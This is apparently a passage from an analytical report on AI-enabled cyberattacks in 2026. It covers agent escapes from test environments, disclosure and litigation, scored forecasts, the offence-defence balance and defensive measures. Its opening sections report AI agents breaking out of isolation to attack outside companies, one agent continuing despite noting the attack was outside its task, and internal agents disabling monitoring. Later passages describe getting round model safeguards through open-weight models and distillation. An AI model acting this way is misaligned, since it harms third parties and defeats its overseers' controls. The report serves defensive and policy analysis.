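The agents entered real companies' systems for different reasons, so no single precaution would have prevented all the incidents. Checking the internet connection before each run would have exposed Irregular's error, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents defeated the isolation using previously unknown flaws in software the tests depended on. OpenAI says it is now building its controls so that breaking one does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

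Clearer instructions are easy to give and probably help. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its prompt had stated which systems were off limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told its agents what they were prohibited from doing online. However, one of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face might be outside its task and still reasoned in favour of continuing. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that security boundaries must therefore be part of the infrastructure, "outside the agent's reasoning". AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own tests.

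Monitoring is useful only if responders are willing to stop the test. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's new rule is to pause the activity unless responders can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research, but the alert of 27 June shows why waiting for certainty is dangerous.

These precautions also make tests slower and sometimes less realistic, since real attackers can download tools and look things up. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training. OpenAI also paused some training. The pauses carry a safety risk too, because developers who test less may release models whose abilities they understand poorly.

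### Responsibility and disclosure

Several organisations may contribute to an accident of this kind. Irregular's environment had the faulty connection, but the developers had switched off safeguards and could have read the records of what their models did. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That seems right, because the company that supplies a model for testing is well placed to insist on proper isolation.

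Victims depend on disclosure because they may not notice an intrusion. Google knew about its three cases in July but announced them only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the cases did not warrant public disclosure because its model had caused no harm and had stopped. Those may be reasons to avoid publicity, but they are not reasons to avoid telling the three companies. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of code, in May.

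Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful models. This is unlikely in the main case, because Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were. Google's silence is also evidence against a stunt.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safety measures and of being a "public nuisance", which under state law covers conduct that endangers the public. The suit asks a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the conduct. This approach avoids the need to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access, which ordinary hacking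 offences usually require.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The other disclosures support its claim that the problem is widespread, but they do not show that OpenAI took enough care. OpenAI's agents also did more than the agents in Irregular's tests, because they broke through their isolation instead of using a connection left open by mistake.

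*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI could hardly have predicted the particular flaws its agents used, because nobody knew of them. But by 5 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents in these tests were breaking into its own systems, so a further escape was much easier to foresee when it restarted the tests two days later.

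Much of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI's own reports. Bonta's complaint also cites the company's admission in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. If candid reports mainly serve as material for lawsuits, other developers may publish less, unless the law requires them to report such intrusions.

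## Forecasts compared with incidents and losses

Researchers and government agencies predicted AI-assisted attacks for years before the intrusions of 2026, often giving a date and sometimes a probability. The accuracy of those predictions helps in judging how far to trust current forecasts. Whether cyberattacks do more total damage than before AI is a separate question, and the evidence on it is much weaker.

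### The forecasts and their terms

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford to consider technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. Unless defences improved, they expected AI to make labour-intensive attacks such as spear phishing cheaper, so that more people could attack more targets. They also expected more attacks on AI systems themselves, and expected attacks in general to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They gave no probabilities and said their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts".

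The NCSC's assessments are more exact because they use a government yardstick that ties each term to a range of probabilities. "Unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95% or more. If the agency's judgements are accurate, about 17 of every 20 events that it calls "highly likely" should happen.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that over the next two years AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving familiar methods. It considered more advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase attacks on systems without the latest patches. It called "fully automated, end-to-end" advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", but warned that "technical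 surprise is likely".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack and that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks.

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that they expected advanced models to transform both attack and defence. They wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), "The timeline is not years, it is months."

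The NCSC's latest forecasts run to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Richard Horne, the agency's head, said in a mid-2026 speech that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The summary of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, an article on the same speech, says that hackers "will" do so, turning a probability of 55–75% into a certainty. Martin reports that the NCSC's annual review in November called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the agency judged it equally probable that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by that year.

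| Prediction | Made | What had happened by early December 2026 | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper spear phishing against more targets (Brundage and colleagues) | February 2018 | Models write tailored emails for a few cents, and criminals rent services that use them | Shown in tests and seen in real attacks |
| More attacks on AI systems (Brundage and colleagues) | February 2018 | Attackers have tried to mislead AI malware analysts and assistants, with few confirmed successes | Seen in real attacks |
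| "Almost certain" rise in the volume and impact of attacks within two years (NCSC) | January 2024 | Several kinds of attack increased, but nobody has measured AI's part | Rise counted, cause unknown |
| Advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025 (NCSC) | January 2024 | The first well-documented case came in September 2025 | Seen in a real attack |
| "Almost certain" rise in attacks on unpatched systems by 2027 (NCSC) | May 2025 | Exploitation of flaws that were already public more than doubled in Google's count | Rise counted, AI's part unknown |
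| Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027 (NCSC) | May 2025 | Google reported an automated attack in November 2026, but it may not have been advanced | Seen in a real attack |
| AI "cannot yet" attack autonomously (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | February 2026 | A model completed a simulated intrusion in April, and reports of real cases followed | Shown in tests and seen in real attacks |
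| Transformation within months (NSA) | June 2026 | Models solved AISI's hardest cyber range, and several countries reported attacks by agents | Shown in tests and seen in real attacks |
| "Likely" use against known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 (RUSI) | Mid-2026 | In August, attackers used models to test known flaws and attacked hundreds of organisations | Seen in a real attack |
| "Highly likely" use of AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028 (Martin) | November 2026 | Still open | Forecast |
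| "Highly likely" routine use by hostile states by 2028 (Constantin) | November 2026 | Still open, though several state groups already use models | Forecast |

Forecasters were mostly right about what attackers would use AI for, but less accurate about how soon AI would act without help. In its 2024 assessment, for example, the NCSC expected AI to give even the most capable states only a "minimal uplift" in lateral movement by early 2026, and to give novices none. By September 2025, a Chinese state group had Claude testing stolen logins inside its victims' networks. The forecast was about right for most attackers, since few of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude for lateral movement.

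Some of the 2018 predictions are hard to score because they point to different outcomes. Brundage and colleagues expected both a wider set of targets and more finely targeted attacks. Phishing has become cheaper to tailor, as they predicted, but the attack frameworks of 2026 often attack any organisation with a suitable weakness. One of their more speculative ideas, that chatbots might "eventually" pose as another person in a video chat, came true quite precisely. Six years later, fraudsters used fake colleagues on a video call to defraud Arup, although the video was probably recorded in advance.

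### Whether fully automated attacks came early

The NCSC's 2025 forecast covered only attacks that were fully automated, end-to-end and advanced. The system that Google described in November 2026 comes close to being fully automated, because no person approved its exploits. It is less clear that the attack was automated from end to end, since a person could have run some of the other scripts on the server.

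The NCSC did not define "advanced". The case arguably qualifies on technique, because working back from a patch to a working exploit used to take an expert, and the NCSC had predicted that AI's most significant contribution would be in finding and exploiting flaws. It looks ordinary in stealth and in the difficulty of the target. The software makers had already released patches, the apparent victims were media, entertainment and education websites, and Otto reports that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Google was describing speed rather than sophistication when it called the adoption of attack frameworks a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*.

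Stealth and difficulty seem closer to what the NCSC meant. Its assessment separately judged that attacks on unpatched systems would almost certainly increase, and it expected only highly capable states to use AI to its full potential in "advanced cyber operations". If so, the November case does not count against the forecast.

An attack on Taiwan's government in July may be a better candidate than the November case, because its target and suspected operator both fit "advanced" better. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a four-day campaign by an operator with suspected links to China. Starting from one government website, AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records.

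The evidence that the Taiwan attack was fully automated is weaker. The title of SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* makes that claim, but the attack came in 12 waves, and a person could have reviewed the results and restarted the agents between them. SecureWorld and Tenable also differ on how far the attack spread. SecureWorld says the system scanned a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies for weaknesses, which is much less serious than breaking in, while Tenable says the operation reached them. Google said in September that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets, but its report covered April to June, before the July attack.

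Even a clear case would not prove the NCSC's forecast unreasonable, because events with a 30% probability should happen about three times in ten. A forecaster who had given the event a 60% probability would deserve more credit, but a single event is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

Claims about what AI could not yet do went out of date quickly. On 16 December 2025, Axios reported that fully autonomous attacks "remain out of reach" because attackers still needed specialised tools, human operators or ways around a model's safeguards. It also said that such attacks now looked unavoidable. Two months later, the International AI Safety Report said that agents failed because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack.

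Both descriptions were reasonable when they appeared, and neither implied that organisations were safe. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find flaws and develop exploits. But anyone who based a year's security budget on AI's limits at the time would have had to revise it within months.

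### Forecasts that are hard to score

The Five Eyes agencies did not define the transformation they predicted, say how many months it would take or give a probability. The Zero Energy results could therefore be read as confirming the forecast, even though most successful attacks still use familiar methods. The agencies were trying to get executives to act, and their advice to patch faster, expose fewer systems and practise responding to incidents would be sound even if the forecast's timing were wrong.

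As a test of its 2024 forecast, the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had used AI effectively. This is a poor test because all three could rise for other reasons, such as the arrival of a new ransomware group, or fall after police action even if AI were greatly helping the remaining attackers. In its annual review later that year, the NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were using AI to increase "the volume and impact" of attacks. This repeats the forecast almost word for word, but a count of such attacks would be more convincing than the agency's statement that its own forecast is coming true.

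The NCSC's forecast about ransomware by 2028 is better because it names a method, a kind of victim and a date. However, whether it comes true may depend on what counts as "AI-powered malware". If the term includes malware that a model helped to write, ransomware criminals have probably used it already. The International AI Safety Report quotes a finding that a group called APT INC deployed a data-destroying script probably written by a language model. If the term covers only malware that queries a model while running, the known examples are mostly experiments. The forecast would be easier to judge fairly if the NCSC defined the term before the first disputed case.

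### Whether attacks do more damage in total

Ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 44% the year before. This share could have risen because other kinds of breach became less common. The proportion of victims who refused to pay also rose, from 64% to 69%. All these figures predate the agents that worried officials in 2026.

British figures are more recent. Constantin reports that the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026. Of these, 337 needed the agency's support, and it rated 80 as nationally significant. In the previous year, the agency supported 429 cases and rated 204 of them as nationally significant. In the year before that, it supported 430 and rated 89 as nationally significant. The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled and then fell by more than half, while models kept improving.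 Changes in how the agency classifies incidents may explain some of this. These counts are no evidence that better models had increased the number of serious attacks in Britain by August 2026.

Computer Weekly reports that British infrastructure faced 200 attacks linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with the 337 incidents of all kinds that needed the NCSC's support in a year, because it presumably includes many attacks that failed or did little harm. The attacks amount to an annual rate of 480, but the higher number is not evidence of a surge.

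Losses are harder to count than incidents. The NCSC cites government research that estimates the cost of malicious cyber activity to British organisations at £14.7 billion a year, rather than adding up recorded losses. A few very large cases can also account for much of a year's losses. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025, and the NCSC said the attack contributed to the British economy growing by only 0.1% in the third quarter. Total losses could jump or fall depending on whether another attack of that size succeeds, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

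Fraud and ransomware losses have moved in opposite directions. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose by about a third between 2023 and 2024, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. Over the same period, ransom payments fell by about a third from $1.25 billion, according to Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Fraudsters and ransomware groups could use the same AI models, so AI alone can't explain both trends. Police action and victims' refusal to pay probably reduced ransom income. The fraud figures also include many scams that involve no break-in.

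Insurers often know what an attack cost because their clients have to document it. But their data cover only organisations that buy insurance, and insurers often require those organisations to have better security than average. The number of claims per policy is a better measure than total payouts, which also rise when more organisations buy cover. Even so, it provides little evidence of AI's role, because an insurer can settle a claim without knowing whether the attacker used a model to write the malware.

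The International AI Safety Report assesses AI's role in several trends between 2024 and 2025. It cites a 32% rise in attacks on logins and other forms of identity in the first half of 2025, and an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks. It judges AI "very likely" to have contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, because current systems are clearly capable of such work and several sources have reported criminals using them. AI's contribution to data theft and ransomware seems limited and probably secondary to other factors. These judgements are sensible, but "contributed" could mean that AI caused anywhere from a twentieth of the increase to most of it.

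### No rise in September, a marked rise in November

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, published on 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the growing number of flaws. Neither article quotes an official on this point. Later in November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and agencies in several other countries published their own warnings.

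These statements can all be true because they refer to different quantities. Suppose the NCSC receives 150 reports a month, close to its recent average, and two of them involve AI. If the number involving AI rises to 12 and the rest stay the same, AI-assisted attacks increase sixfold, but the total rises by less than 7%. If the increase came from existing attackers switching to AI, the total would not rise.

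Chance could also hide a rise in serious attacks. Eighty nationally significant incidents a year is about 13 every two months. If incidents happened independently, chance would typically move the two-month total by three or four, while a 20% increase would add fewer than three. The lack of a visible rise in September was therefore weak evidence that serious attacks had not begun to increase.

Information about incidents also becomes public late. The European Commission confirmed the intrusion into its systems four weeks after detecting it, so the case was not yet being discussed publicly when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November.

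### Why AI's share is hard to measure

An AI-assisted attack enters the statistics only after several things have happened:

recorded AI attacks = all attacks × share using AI × share noticed × share reported × share recognised as AI

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 attacks use AI. If victims notice half of those 300, report 40% of the ones they notice, and investigators recognise AI in a quarter of the reports, the official count of attacks using AI is 15. If investigators then learn to recognise AI in three quarters of the reports, the count triples to 45 even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

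Many victims don't notice an intrusion on their own. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected compromise, more than four times the number of attacks reported to the NCSC's incident team. Some of those alerts will have been false alarms, but others will have been the victim's first sign of trouble. Victims who do notice an intrusion may not report it. A company that can restore its files from a backup, for example, might see no benefit in telling customers or the authorities unless the law requires it. An increase in reports after a new legal duty or a well-publicised warning may therefore reflect a change in victims' behaviour rather than an increase in attacks.

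Whether incident records show AI's role depends partly on how investigators record attacks. Anthropic fitted all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity into MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which has no entry for AI directing an attack. A database built on the catalogue could therefore list every technique used in an AI-run intrusion without recording that AI ran it. According to TechInformed, Verizon's 2025 report relied on the AI platforms' own reports for evidence that attackers were using generative AI. The Verizon report also cited a partner's finding that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled in two years, but that figure depends on how reliably the partner could identify such text.

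Annual reports add a long delay. Verizon's 2026 report ends with incidents from October 2025. If its schedule stays the same, attacks from November 2026 onwards will first appear in the 2028 report, the year by which the NCSC's latest forecasts are supposed to come true.

A perfect count of attacks involving AI would not show how many of them happened because of AI. If attackers used AI in half of all attacks, but nine in ten of those would have happened anyway, AI would be responsible for only one attack in 20. It might still have made the other attacks that used it faster or more damaging. To estimate AI's effect, researchers need to compare similar attacks with and without it. If a criminal service such as EvilTokens closes, for example, a later fall in the same kind of fraud would suggest how much the service had contributed. This comparison would work only if customers did not quickly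 move to a rival, and it would measure the effect of the whole service, including the parts that did not use AI.

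## Whether attackers or defenders gain more, and what defenders can do

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models, and incident counts can't yet show which side the models help more. Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term has covered several things, including each side's spending, the difficulty of an attack, the damage it does and the incentive to attack at all. One of these can rise while another falls. For example, if AI agents broke into many more small firms while banks became harder to rob, attacks would be more common but total losses might fall.

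### The case for attackers

A break-in needs only one route to work. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs": any one of many routes will do (OR), but every step along that route has to succeed (AND). In a simple version with n independent routes of three steps each,

chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − p₁ × p₂ × p₃)^n

If an attack route has three steps, each with a 30% chance of success, it works 2.7% of the time. A person who tries five such routes before moving on to another company gets in about 13% of the time. An agent that tries 50 gets in about 75% of the time, even if it is no better than the person at any individual step.

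Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and therefore concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only uniform automated scanning (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). An AI agent can examine even a small firm's custom software, forgotten web addresses and old versions of its code, so being obscure no longer offers much protection.

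Attackers can also let AI act on its own more easily than defenders can. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon, opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are all technical while defenders' are all political. The paper argues that an attacker gets a clear signal when an exploit works, which an automated system needs to try again and improve, but a defender often doesn't. After a night without incident, Harrow Valves can't tell whether its new firewall rule stopped an intruder or nobody tried to get in.

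A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders work on live systems, and a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole company. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that knocks out the company's IT. Defenders are also held up by problems that buying an AI product does not solve. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, relays the NCSC's examples: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to patch, and getting approval for a firewall change that might break something.

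This argument is convincing for changes to live systems, but less so for finding flaws in source code, where a crash is as clear a signal to the defender as to the attacker, and the developer can test a patch on a copy. The argument also overstates how freely attackers can make mistakes. A state group that has spent months getting into a ministry can lose its access through one noisy mistake, while an extortion gang that fails at Harrow can try the next company. Being able to fail without serious consequences is therefore most useful to criminals who don't care whom they rob.

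### The case for defenders

Software makers can search their own code for bugs before releasing it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of a bug in the database software SQLite that human reviewers had missed. Google found it with AI and fixed it before release, so attackers never had a chance to use it.

One fix can also protect many people. Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150 reached everyone whose browser updated automatically. Defenders can remove whole classes of flaw as well. Memory errors typically make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes each year, according to Aspen Digital, part of the American policy organisation the Aspen Institute. Meserole suggests using agents to rewrite old software in languages that prevent such errors.

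Defenders can also see their whole network. An intruder starts out knowing little about it and has to explore, which leaves traces. Defenders can use these traces only if they keep records of activity on the network and read them.

Some evidence suggests that defenders were making progress before the models of 2026. Aspen Digital reports that more than half of the software scanned by the testing company Veracode now has no obvious major flaws, up from less than a quarter in 2010. Customers of Cobalt, which tests companies' defences, took 112 days to fix their most serious flaws in 2017 and 37 days in 2024. But the share of applications with known flaws left open for more than a year rose from 42% to 49%. These companies' customers pay to have their security tested, so they probably do better than average. In Verizon's broader sample, the median time to fix flaws under active attack increased.

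Aspen Digital also sees the growing use of zero-days as a success, because better defences have forced attackers to use expensive flaws instead of old, cheap ones. That view was reasonable when an expert needed weeks to find a zero-day, but it is less reassuring now that a search costing under $20,000 can find dozens of flaws in a well-protected operating system.

### What happens when both sides search harder

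Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers make enough effort to find A of them, and defenders make enough effort to find D. The two sides search independently, nobody adds new flaws, and a flaw that defenders have found no longer counts as a zero-day. For values of A and D up to N,

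expected zero-days = A × (1 − D / N)

The table gives the results for a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort. The model leaves out the fact that a patch doesn't protect anyone until they install it, so the last column accounts for this. It assumes that a slow firm has installed half of the available patches and that attackers can exploit every flaw the patches reveal.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days | Flaws usable against the slow firm |
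|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 25 | 19 | 31 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 56 |
| 90 | 9 | 54 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra searching mainly gives attackers more zero-days. Past the halfway point, defenders have found so many flaws that few are left for attackers to use as zero-days. A firm that patches at once then becomes much safer, but a firm that patches slowly hardly benefits. The last column is a worst case, because attackers are known to exploit only a small fraction of published flaws. Even allowing for this, the slow firm would benefit less than the prompt one.

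Nobody knows how far along this curve real software is. Mozilla found far more flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview than with the model before it, so the earlier search had missed many, and the later one may have too.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run effect of automated searching for flaws ambiguous. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, they may find the same flaws more often, which would help defenders. There is little evidence for this. Maintainers had already patched less than 1% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, but this figure doesn't measure how many flaws attackers had found and kept secret.

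In the model, defenders gain the advantage in the long run only if they can find most flaws faster than developers add new ones. Fixing flaws makes this harder because, as the security blog Shostack + Friends points out, any change to code may introduce a new problem.

### Large companies, hospitals and small firms

The model also assumes that defenders invest more when the danger grows, but Murphy and Stone argue that many do not. They distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, such as the largest technology companies, from "trailing-edge" ones, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and patch slowly. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year.

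Spending so little may have seemed sensible when there were more vulnerable firms than attackers had time to rob, but it is riskier if agents can attack them all cheaply. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to spend more only after a costly attack. They also warn that matching today's best defenders won't be enough, because exploits will appear sooner than they do now.

The defenders' advantages therefore depend heavily on the organisation. Google can search its own code first, while Harrow writes no software and has to wait for its suppliers. Harrow's browsers and cloud email may update themselves within days, which gives it part of Google's advantage without any work, but its gateway does not update itself. A hospital may have to keep a scanner running until the manufacturer confirms that an update is safe. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the scanner, no patch will come, and any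 flaw found in it stays useful to attackers until the hospital replaces it or disconnects it from the network.

Slow approvals are a problem for large organisations too. They may need approval from several committees, where Harrow needs it from one owner, but they also have test systems and staff on duty overnight. With practice and rules agreed in advance, they could make many decisions in minutes. That would weaken Chismon's objection in the long run, though it won't help much with the attacks of the next few months.

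In the short run, attackers probably gain more against organisations that patch slowly, while the largest software makers have a fair chance of staying ahead. Recent incidents only partly support this. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency has responded to numerous incidents involving attack frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Without knowing how many attempts failed, we can't tell from these cases which kinds of organisation resist attacks best.

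### What organisations can do

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) and CISA both report that attackers use attack frameworks to speed up familiar methods. Familiar defences should therefore still help. In the OR-of-ANDs calculation, they can do so by reducing the number of routes into a network or by making a step on each route harder.

| Change to the network | Chance that at least one route works |
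|---|---|
| None (50 routes, 30% chance per step) | 75% |
| Half as many routes | 50% |
| One step on every route cut from 30% to 10% | 36% |
| Both | 20% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real routes are not independent, since one stolen administrator's password may open many of them. But the example shows why CISA recommends several layers of defence. Two imperfect changes together cut the risk by almost three quarters, although no single change makes this network safe.

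**Exposing fewer systems.** An attacker on the internet can't directly attack a machine that the internet can't reach, even with a zero-day. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means exposing only the functions that people need for their work. At Harrow, that might mean switching off an old test server and a supplier portal nobody uses. This takes little work compared with patching them for years, but someone first has to find out that they exist. The gateway has to stay, because staff need it to work from home.

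**Faster patching.** Patching sooner gives attackers less time to use a published flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours. Verizon's median is 43 days, and few firms will close that gap just by having their existing staff work harder. *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026) describes the agency's more practical rule of updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. Where an organisation can't patch promptly, CISA suggests that it consider removing the system. Patching does not protect against zero-days, and an automatic update can still break something.

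**Removing exposed credentials.** Martin reports that most of the models that reached real companies' systems during tests over the summer got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. The owner of an exposed password has to change it, because even after it is deleted from a public file, an agent can read it in the file's earlier versions. Changing the password takes little effort but can stop any forgotten program that still uses the old one from working.

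Phishing-resistant login makes a stolen password much less useful, but it protects only accounts that people log in to. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes how agents in the ConnectWise case entered customers' systems as a trusted application, with no person signing in. Organisations therefore also need to list the accounts their software uses and give each one as few rights as possible. Phishing-resistant login also can't fix faulty permissions. In the attacks on South Korean financial institutions, some services returned sensitive data in response to a valid identifier without properly checking that the requester was entitled to it.

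**Segmented networks.** Dividing a network into sections is meant to stop an intruder on one machine from reaching all the others. GPT-6.2 Astra still reached its goal in every run on the segmented Zero Energy network, though it typically needed about 15 hours. Against the strongest models, segmentation may mainly give defenders more time to respond. It also works badly if administrators leave shortcuts between sections for convenience.

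**Detecting noisy agents.** TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* explains that attack frameworks can succeed by persisting and making many attempts, without new exploits. The number of attempts can make them conspicuous. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. Harrow's clerk does not work at that pace, so even a simple rule could flag the activity.

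Other agents are harder to spot. In South Korea, according to Vehent, the requests came from dozens of addresses in several countries, and none looked abnormal on its own. They looked suspicious only in combination, for example when one session touched unusually many customers' records while similar requests arrived from changing addresses. To detect such patterns, a company has to keep its logs in one place and compare them. Rules that combine weak signs can also raise many false alarms.

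Roth notes that an alert may arrive within seconds, while deciding whether to shut down a production system can still take an hour. Organisations can make some of these decisions in advance. The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, Harrow could let software lock the clerk's account at night, but should not let it disconnect the server that runs the production line.

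Chismon acknowledges that making autonomous defence safe enough for wider use is still an unsolved problem, and advises starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports. The NCSC is working on the problem by building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

### Limits on access to models

AI companies and governments can also try to keep the strongest models away from attackers. Safeguards make a model refuse harmful requests, and account bans remove users who get around them. Vehent lists several successes. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disabled accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, and by October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks. These figures don't measure how many attacks were prevented, and a banned user can open another account. Safeguards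 also work less well against requests that look legitimate, as the 2025 espionage group showed.

Early access gives vetted defenders a strong model before everyone else gets it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both do this. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows why a head start could matter. If defenders have found 90 of a program's 100 flaws and attackers have found 10, attackers can expect only one zero-day. If defenders have found 10 and attackers have found 90, attackers can expect 81.

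How much defenders benefit depends on how quickly maintainers write patches and users install them, and most of the open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview have no known patch yet. A long head start doesn't help a hospital that can't install the patches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that defensive research may shift the balance in unpredictable ways, since a tool that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too.

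The US government also intervened in releases of advanced models in 2026. Delaying or restricting a release can give defenders time, as an early-access programme does, but a government can apply the delay to every company within its jurisdiction. The time is useful only if defenders act on it, and a one-month delay would end before the typical organisation in Verizon's data had fixed a flaw already under attack. Withdrawing a model that is already in use also takes it away from defenders. Meserole describes a milder arrangement in which AI companies voluntarily share information with the government, which can warn officials about a model's abilities without restricting access to it.

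The main objection to all of these limits is that attackers can use open-weight models instead. The attackers who used ARTEX in South Korea relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, an open-weight model. Vehent argues that bans work only while attackers choose to be customers, because otherwise there is no account to suspend. Developers can also get around limits on closed models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole warns that this can transfer the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. The warning is plausible, although the companies Meserole represents also have a commercial interest in preventing rivals from copying their models.

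The usual reply is that restrictions still delay attackers, since leading open models are some months behind closed ones and a single generation of models was enough to change the result on Zero Energy. Keeping the newest models from attackers may therefore protect well-defended organisations for a while. It protects Harrow much less, because a mid-range model can find an unpatched gateway or a reused password.

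Illegal resale and theft also weaken the limits, because they let attackers use closed models through pooled or stolen accounts. Providers can check customers' identities and look for unusual patterns of use, which makes such access more expensive and less reliable but doesn't end it.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Vetted access works well for a security company that applies in advance, but poorly for a firm like Harrow, which may not discover that it needs such a model until an attack has begun. Harrow would be better off arranging beforehand for a vetted security company to help or, if somebody there knows how to run one, keeping an open-weight model ready.
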